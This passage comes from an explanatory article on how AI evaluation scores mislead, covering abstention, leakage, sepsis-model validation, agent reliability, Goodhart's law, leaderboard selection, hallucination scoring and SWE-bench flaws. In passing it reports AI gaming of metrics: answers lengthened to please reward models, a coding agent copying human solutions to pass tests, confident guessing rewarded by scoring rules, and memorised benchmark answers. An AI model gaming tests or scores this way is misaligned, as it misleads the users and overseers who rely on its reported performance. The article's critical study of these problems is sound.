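| Precision | 28.8% | 53.4% |
| Ill patients whom the tool finds | 80 | 55 |
| Ill patients who get no result | 0 | 40 |

Every percentage improves, and the tool now meets the 99% accuracy requirement, but it finds 25 fewer ill patients. Whether this version is better for the hospital depends on what happens to the 500 patients who get no result. If doctors examine them all and diagnose them correctly, the hospital finds 95 of the 100 ill patients, up from 80. If the hospital treats "no result" as an all-clear, it finds 55.

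Abstaining is therefore useful when someone competent has time to take over the cases. But accuracy on the answered cases means little without the coverage. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases that the system itself gets right, which falls from 97.8% to 94.5% in this example.

An accuracy–coverage curve shows the whole trade-off. The tester ranks the cases by the system's confidence in its answer, sets a minimum confidence, and calculates the accuracy on the cases above it. Repeating this for every possible minimum produces the curve. At 100% coverage it gives ordinary accuracy, and if confidence is a good guide to correctness, accuracy rises as coverage falls. A supplier who quotes only an accuracy figure could have taken it from any point on the curve. (Scoring "I don't know" as a wrong answer, as many tests of language models do, has the opposite effect and rewards guessing.)

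### Who gets the confident mistakes

The curve is an average, so it can hide what happens to a subgroup. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. In each, models tend to rely on a spurious correlation, such as the one between fluid around the lung and the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. The researchers grouped the cases by the right answer and the misleading feature, so patients with fluid but no tube or other support device formed one group.

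As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. That group's accuracy fell on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour and the misleading feature was gender. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. It rose steadily only on a language task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When coverage on that task dropped from 100% to 50%, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next lowest group's rose from 77% to 95%, widening the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 20.

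This happens because abstaining removes only the mistakes that a model makes with low confidence. A model that relies on chest tubes can wrongly report, with high confidence, that an untreated patient has no fluid, and that mistake stays in the score. Jones and colleagues define an answer's margin as the model's confidence, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins closest to zero. The groups with the lowest accuracy had disproportionately many large negative margins.

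A worked example shows how far the average and a group can diverge. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for the larger group, 90% of cases, is centred on 1.5, and the curve for the smaller group on −0.25. The model answers only when its confidence is at least 1:

| | Accuracy when it answers everything | Accuracy when it abstains | Coverage when it abstains |
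|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (90% of cases) | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Smaller group (10% of cases) | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| All cases | 88% | 96% | 66% |

The model is wrong more often than right about the smaller group, so requiring more confidence before it answers raises the proportion of wrong answers for that group. Average accuracy still rises by nearly eight points, partly because the smaller group now makes up only 5% of the answered cases.

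Jones and colleagues also compared each model with an artificial one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each confidence level, but spread them across the groups without favouring any. The real models did substantially worse on the group with the lowest accuracy, so abstaining mainly helped groups that already had high accuracy. As a remedy, they trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups before allowing them to abstain, and abstaining then raised every group's accuracy. This training requires group labels, which developers often do not have.

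### Facebook's 97%

A company that publishes its own figures can also choose the denominator. In early 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found about 97% before any user reported it. The denominator is the hate speech Facebook removed, so hateful posts that stayed up do not affect the figure.

In *Facebook Says AI Will Clean Up the Platform. Its Own Engineers Have Doubts* (2021), Seetharaman, Horwitz and Scheck of the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents from that March. Facebook's staff had estimated that the posts its automated systems removed accounted for only 3% to 5% of all views of hate speech on the platform. This estimate and the company's published figure, the share of removed posts that its software found, can both be right. If users post 10,000 hateful messages and the company removes 400, of which its software found 388,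 then the software found 97% of the removals and the company removed 4% of the hate speech. If the company stopped acting on users' reports, it would remove 12 fewer posts and its published figure would rise to 100%.

Facebook answered that the internal estimate left out other steps, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people. It preferred to be judged on prevalence, the share of all views that are of hate speech, which it put at about 5 in 10,000. Prevalence counts views of the posts that stay up, so it better measures what users see. But it is an average over everything people view on Facebook, so it can fall when they view more holiday photographs, even if they see as much hate speech as before.

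## When the test differs from the work

A performance requirement sets the score a system must reach on a test, but the buyer needs the system to do its work well. A good test score carries over to the work only if the system had no access to the test's answers and the cases in the work resemble those in the test. The people who receive the output must also understand it and act on it, and the system must keep performing as well as it did on the day of the test.

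Losses at these steps multiply. Suppose the hospital's working tool finds 80 of 100 ill patients in its acceptance test but 65 of every 100 in use, because the patients are different. If doctors follow up four in five of its correct alarms, 52 of every 100 ill patients get treatment because of the tool, although the supplier can still truthfully report a recall of 80%.

### Answers that leak into the test

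Developers test a model on cases they kept out of its training, because it could otherwise score well by memorising them. Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model anyway.

A well-documented example is the prediction of preterm birth from the electrical activity of the womb. In 2008 researchers published recordings from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues, 2020) identified 24 machine learning studies that used them. Many reported near-perfect predictions, although preterm birth remains hard to predict in practice. Eleven of the 24 studies seemed to make the same mistake.

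Thirty-eight cases give a model little to learn from, so many teams use oversampling, which adds artificial cases of the rarer class. A popular method called SMOTE makes each one by blending two similar real cases. This is legitimate if the team sets the test data aside first and oversamples only the training data. The 11 studies appear to have oversampled before splitting the data. Matching the 262 full-term records would take 224 artificial preterm ones, so most "preterm" records in the test would be blends of records that the model had largely seen in training. The real preterm records in the test would have close copies in the training data, so a model could do very well just by recognising near-duplicates.

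Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11 methods and tried both orders. These are the results for the seven studies that had reported an area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance:

| | ROC area across the seven studies |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Rebuilt, oversampling after the split | 0.47 to 0.62 |

They had to guess some details that the studies left out. They chose the most favourable options, but still could not get near the published results without the mistake. They also generated 10,000 random data points and labelled a random 10% of them positive, so there was nothing to learn. Oversampling before the split gave a ROC area of 0.95, and oversampling after it gave 0.48.

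Winter and colleagues use the case to show what their audit catalogue should catch, but they wrongly report that every paper on the dataset made this mistake. Vandewiele and colleagues found three papers with sound methods, and their results were modest. One paper's model detected 68% of the preterm births at a specificity of 71%. Another's was 89% accurate on a subset of the recordings where always answering "full term" would have been 86% accurate.

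Simple arithmetic can sometimes expose such a mistake. With 38 preterm cases, recall over the whole dataset can be 97.4% (37/38) or 100%, but not 99%. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops more general checks. When applied to published preterm-birth scores, these checks showed that the original 300 records could not have produced those scores under the assumed test procedure.

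Answers can also leak through how files are stored. Winter and colleagues describe a 2013 contest to recognise whales in sound recordings, in which one team got almost 100% accuracy from the lengths, timestamps and order of the files, without using the sound. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar fault in a contest to detect signals from extraterrestrial life. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels without resetting the timestamps, so competitors could easily predict the labels from the timestamps.

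A random split does not keep the test data independent of the training data when several cases come from the same source. *UniqueShip* (2026) examined two datasets for classifying ships by their sound, in which recordings of the same ship often ended up in both the training and the test data. With stricter rules for the split, the F1 score fell by 13 to 14 points on one dataset and by 61 points on the other. A hospital that put one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set would risk the same error.

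Winter and colleagues' catalogue includes a check for leakage, but they admit that wrong splits are hard to detect in large datasets and that this part of the audit is qualitative. The catalogue also requires a field test on entirely new data from the second of its four criticality levels upwards. A whale detector that relied on file timestamps would probably fail this test.

### Cues that stop working elsewhere

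Even without leakage, a model can score well on test data from the same source as its training data by relying on a spurious correlation, such as the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) examined how this develops during training, using images of tissue from several hospitals. As training went on, accuracy tended to rise slowly on hospitals included in the training data and fall on one that wasn't. The study found such reversals on four of five other datasets. A developer who stops training when the score on familiar data peaks may therefore have trained for too long.

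The best-known medical case of a model scoring worse elsewhere than in its developer's tests is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an ROC area of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Epic answered that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better by reducing false alarms. That may be good advice, but the choice of threshold can't explain the 0.63, because the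 ROC area covers every threshold.

Epic and the researchers reached different results partly because they were predicting different things. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input can raise the score without giving them any warning. Accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with areas under the ROC curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

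Epic released a second version in 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, it uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases they counted:

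| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall if those cases count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version is clearly better. At the same four systems, the old one had ROC areas between 0.65 and 0.84, while the new one's results agree with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital still could not copy another's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would find fewer than 60% of the cases in Michigan, where the threshold had to be 14. A higher ROC area does not always mean higher precision either. MetroHealth has a higher area than Oregon but lower precision, partly because sepsis is less common at MetroHealth.

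The last two rows concern patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores for these patients during that hour, so the study excluded the patients. Perhaps no tool could have warned about them in time, but a hospital that expects the model to find 60% of all its sepsis cases will see it find fewer.

The alerts may also have influenced which patients were counted as having sepsis. Under the study's definition, a patient had sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to do both. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, so the effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the model saves lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first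 version as of August 2025.

### A fixed test and the wider population of tasks

A score on a fixed list of test items is weaker evidence about other tasks than about the items themselves. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy over the wider population of tasks they are supposed to represent. If a system's answers vary from run to run, repeating the test enough times will measure its accuracy on those items as precisely as needed, but it can't remove the uncertainty about items that aren't in the test.

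Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the formula. With M tasks drawn at random from the population and N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

variance = V / M + W / (M × N)

where V is the variance of the success probability from task to task, and W is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More attempts reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

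In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. Even the larger figure is correct only if the tasks are a random sample. If they were chosen because they were easy to grade, neither figure includes the resulting error.

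### Answers that people have to use

An accurate system is of little use if the person using it gives it the wrong details or ignores its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this effect for medical chatbots in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten, and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source.

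| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | below 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | below 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question. Some left out important symptoms, and some did not use a correct suggestion from the chatbot. Tests in which a language model played the patients did not predict these failures, so a developer can't rely on them as a cheaper substitute.

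All three models date from 2024, so the figures are not estimates for current chatbots. More medical knowledge would have helped little, because the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. That left about five percentage points to gain, while about 60 were lost in the conversation. A newer model could recover many of those 60 points by asking better questions or stating its main suggestion more clearly, but a test that gives the model the full description at the start can't show whether it does.

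The participants were also reading about an invented illness rather than suffering from a real one. Someone in pain may describe their symptoms more fully, or less clearly.

### Succeeding every time

An agent with an average success rate of 80% might succeed 80% of the time on every task, or it might always succeed on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% of tasks always succeed, the rest never |
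|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts | 17% | 80% |

The 17% is 0.8 to the eighth power, assuming that the attempts are independent. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. If an agent writes programs that a computer can check, pass@k may be the right measure, because the user can discard the failures. An agent that issues refunds needs a high pass^k. The second agent in the table is also easier to work with, since its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

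A tester can't calculate either measure from the average alone, so they have to repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts at a task, raising 80% to the fifth power gives a 32.8% chance of five successes in a row, but this method overestimates on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five of the 20 attempts that contain only successes, which is 4,368 out of 15,504, or 28.2%.

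Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first posted in February, propose a broader set of measures. Their main ones, apart from safety, are these:

- Consistency asks whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same. For outcomes, the score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed.
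- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes are tool failures, different data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with what happened. The score is one minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

The first agent in the table has an outcome consistency of 0.36, and the second has the maximum of 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1 for outcome consistency, and if it always states a confidence of zero, it has perfect predictability too. A requirement that used these measures without a minimum success rate would accept an agent that does nothing.

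Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier review had found free of errors. They ran each task five times and also with five rewordings of its instructions. Over that period, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but rewording the instructions lowered the performance of many.

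The results for predictability were mixed. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks could be well calibrated by stating 80% confidence every time, which would not tell anyone which results to check. On τ-bench, models got better at giving successes higher confidence than failures, but on GAIA they did not noticeably improve, and some of the latest models got worse at it.

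These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software. With 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. Five runs are also few for measuring consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but the formula would give it 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the exact scores.

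Milletarì and Kundu's framework, published in November 2026, distinguishes between attempts at a task, tasks within a scenario, and scenarios such as retail or banking support. They applied it to Qwen-3.8-27b, an open-weight model, before and after extra training, on 507 tasks in five business scenarios. The average success rate rose in every scenario, by between 3.9 and 14.5 percentage points. But with five attempts per task, the two versions no longer differed significantly in their chance of succeeding at least once, and with 20 attempts they were almost equal. The estimated chance of succeeding every time did rise, so the training had mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes.

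The averages also hid declines on some tasks. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126. Many of these changes could be due to chance, since only 164 of the 417 were statistically significant on their own. A company that relied on a task that got worse would still want to know before switching versions.

### Scoring the finished job

Some newer tests avoid several of these gaps by judging the finished work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do, and counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and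 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is very rapid progress on a demanding measure. An agent passes only if a client would accept the whole result, so choosing the right option from a list or getting most of the steps right isn't enough. The index has 240 projects, so a score of 41.3% means about 99 successes. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the true rate would probably lie between 35% and 48%.

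The projects in the index are not a random sample of all remote work. The index leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, so an agent never has to find out that the client wanted something different from the brief. The score gives every project equal weight, whether it took the professional two hours or a hundred, and it does not show whether the agent would succeed again on the same project. It also leaves out the time the client spends checking the results. An agency that receives 100 results, about 41 of them acceptable, has to inspect all 100 unless the agent can reliably point out its failures.

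## What happens when people and models work towards the number

A metric can be a good guide to quality until people try to raise it. If the hospital compares several tools whose developers had no accuracy target, the more accurate ones may well be better, because a tool that recognises the illness more reliably misses fewer patients and raises fewer false alarms. Once a contract requires 99% accuracy, suppliers can reach it by raising the decision threshold, and the most accurate tools may then be the ones that detect the fewest patients with the illness.

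The economist Charles Goodhart described this effect in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He warned that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which it happens:

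- Regressional: a score is partly quality and partly noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. The best of 20 models on one test will usually do worse on the next.
- Extremal: pushing a metric to extreme values leads to cases where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A simple model of how dose affects recovery may fit the doses in its training data. A program that searches for the dose with the best predicted recovery may choose one far above any of them.
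- Causal: the metric and the goal rise together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model that learns to predict people's ratings may reward length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that training a chatbot to please such a model would make its answers longer but no better.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the metric. A coding agent can pass a test by copying the human solution from the project's later history, so the research group Epoch AI deletes that history before it tests agents.

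Only the adversarial variant requires someone with different aims. A developer who sincerely wants the best tool and picks the highest score ends up with the same inflated figure as one who wants to mislead the buyer, so rules against cheating deal with only part of the problem. Some cases are hard to classify. ShotSpotter's reviewers raise their company's contract score with every alert they send, but a reviewer who sends a doubtful alert may simply be cautious.

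The damage from optimising a metric depends on how wrong the metric can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal occur. If a metric occasionally gives a terrible system an excellent score, a developer who searches hard enough for excellent scores is likely to find that system.

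### The best of many versions

Suppose a supplier builds several versions of the hospital's tool, all with a true recall of 80%, and tests each on 100 ill patients. Chance moves each result by about four percentage points, and the supplier reports the highest.

| Versions tested | Expected recall of the best one | Chance that at least one reaches 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 13% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 50% |
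| 20 | 87.2% | 94% |
| 100 | 89.4% | over 99.9% |

If the contract requires 85%, a supplier with one version will probably fail, while a supplier with 20 equally good versions will almost certainly pass. The table was calculated as if chance affected each version separately, but versions tested on the same 100 patients tend to miss the same ones, which makes the gain from having more versions smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between their results, the gain would be about half as large.

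Choosing the highest scorer still makes sense when the versions differ in quality. If true recall and test noise each have a standard deviation of four points, the best of 20 versions will typically score about 90% and have a true recall of about 85%. It is better than the average version, but half of its apparent lead is luck. Testing it again on new patients gives an unbiased estimate of its recall.

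### Private tests in a public ranking

The same problem arose in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots now called LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. A lead of 100 points means voters would prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

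*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of their models and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions in the ranking and another 16 in a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10, and no academic laboratory had any.

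To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model in the ranking. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different late versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which developed both models and competes in the ranking.

They also simulated the gain from choosing the best version, but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary. A 100-point gain from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a 50-point gain from 20 requires about 27.

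LMArena's operators made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They called the simulated variation arbitrary and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. They said this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. They added that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

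LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical versions would gain about 14. New votes remove that gain, but a company that picks the version whose style voters like best keeps its advantage, even if the version is no better at anything else. The blogger Simon Willison complained that the operators skipped this issue in their first reply. He argued that a company that can discard its low scores unseen has a strong incentive to game the ranking.

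Companies that test often also receive more of the voters' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this result isn't direct evidence about the live ranking, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and uses a language model as judge.

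Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. LMArena adopted neither proposal in its May 2025 policy. If a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena marks the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. If the earlier 3,000 votes still count, the new votes would reduce an 11-point gain only to about seven points.

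### Why guessing pays

A scoring rule can also reward behaviour that users don't want. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations, the falsehoods that chatbots state confidently, partly to tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and answering "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. A model with no information about someone's birthday can name any date and be right about once in 365 attempts.

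Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a user would want before getting an answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75% and nine at 90%. The question would state the penalty, as some school exams do, so that the model can decide whether to answer.

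OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows below apply the proposed penalties to its figures:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
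| Points with 1 deducted per error | −4 | −51 |
| Points with 3 deducted per error | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts it behind the other model. Neither model was told of a penalty, so the negative scores don't show how they would behave if they were told. The penalised score also has a trivial baseline, since a model that never answers scores zero and beats both.

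OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that the test's graders sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. But developers often quote only the share of answers that are correct. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gives partial credit for it, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

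The algebra shows that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't show how many of a chatbot's falsehoods come from developers pursuing those scores. OpenAI says that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. It argues that developers choose models and training methods by their scores, and so may reject a method that makes a model more honest.

A 2026 follow-up in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested that step on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy (from 49% to 42% for GPT-5), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. With one point deducted per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

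The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. Under the one-point penalty, this alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the double-answer method raised it to 0.30. When errors carried no penalty, the models could not decline, so they used a different method, choosing the better of their two answers. This slightly improved the scores of all four models. At penalties of three and nine points, every model without the double-answer method scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

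The follow-up acknowledges that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A test with a stated penalty for errors measures whether a model can follow that instruction, but the model may still guess freely when no penalty is stated. Three grades are also crude, because a small slip and a dangerous falsehood both count as one error. The follow-up cites a recent "net score" that deducts one point per error, which suits users who want an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, but most popular tests still score an error the same as an admission of ignorance.

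### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard measure of how well AI systems write software. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The change passes if it satisfies automated tests that the model does not see. Some tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that everything else still works.

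In February 2026, OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that the tests reject correct work. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a good solution did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the description.

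About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. If the rest are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so there was little left to gain by writing better code.

The second reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. The problems and their human solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some solutions or problem descriptions in detail, in places word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a detail that the description left out, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that detail from the software's later release notes. The two faults make each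 other worse, because memorized answers help most on problems whose descriptions leave out what the tests require.

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", though it had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the problems had errors. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers.

The automated tests also pass work that the projects would reject. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review agent-written changes that had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean that about 30% of the problems had been solved with an acceptable change. The maintainers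 came from only three projects, and the agents were from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

FrontierCode tries to measure directly whether a code change is acceptable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first version, from the coding company Cognition, which assesses whether a project's maintainer would merge the change, meaning add it to the project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version, which grades each change using hidden tests and a checklist written by maintainers. The checklist covers whether the change behaves correctly, breaks nothing else, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

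Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced a further version, which also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified in February was 80.9%, but the problems and models differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse a model does when it has to satisfy a maintainer. A checklist also only predicts a maintainer's decision. Developers can train models to satisfy it, and a change that meets every item might still be one that nobody on the project wants to maintain.

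### What the remedies cost

Hidden tests prevent a model from memorising the answers, but outsiders can't check the tests for faults. Researchers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests were public. A hidden test may also not stay hidden, because a company that runs its model on its own computers receives every question the tester sends. Even without the questions, a company can submit many versions of its model and keep the best. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines partly secret evaluations, warns that models can also overfit to the formats and subjects popular on a ranking.

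Fresh questions also deal with memorisation, but someone has to keep writing them, and scores from different months are hard to compare if the difficulty changes. Fresh questions don't protect against a developer who trains on similar ones. LMArena's voters supply new requests every day, but Singh and colleagues' training experiment suggests that a model can still learn what such requests have in common.

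Using several metrics makes some tricks harder. A contract with minimums for both accuracy and recall would expose a supplier who had simply raised the threshold. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that sets of metrics behave much like single ones. A supplier can aim to barely meet each minimum and neglect whatever nobody measures. If the buyer instead combines the metrics into a weighted average, the supplier is again working towards a single number.

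Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but they are slow and expensive. OpenAI's audit needed at least six engineers for each of 138 problems. Experts also miss faults. Before SWE-bench Verified was released, 93 developers checked its problems, three to each problem, and many faults remained. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, therefore suggest using experts mainly to check cheaper methods. They also warn that people comparing answers may favour long or assertive ones over accurate ones, which gives developers a reason to make answers longer or more assertive.

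Language models can grade far more work than experts can, but they have their own biases, and evaluators often don't check how reliable the grading is. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. A developer who uses the same judge in training and testing may also produce a model that has learned to get high scores from that judge without doing the task better.

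Experts can check whether an automated score is misleading by grading a random sample of the results that passed. If they reviewed 50 and rejected half, the true share of unacceptable passes would probably lie between 36% and 64%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a problem as large as the one METR found, provided that the supplier can't tell in advance which results the experts will review.

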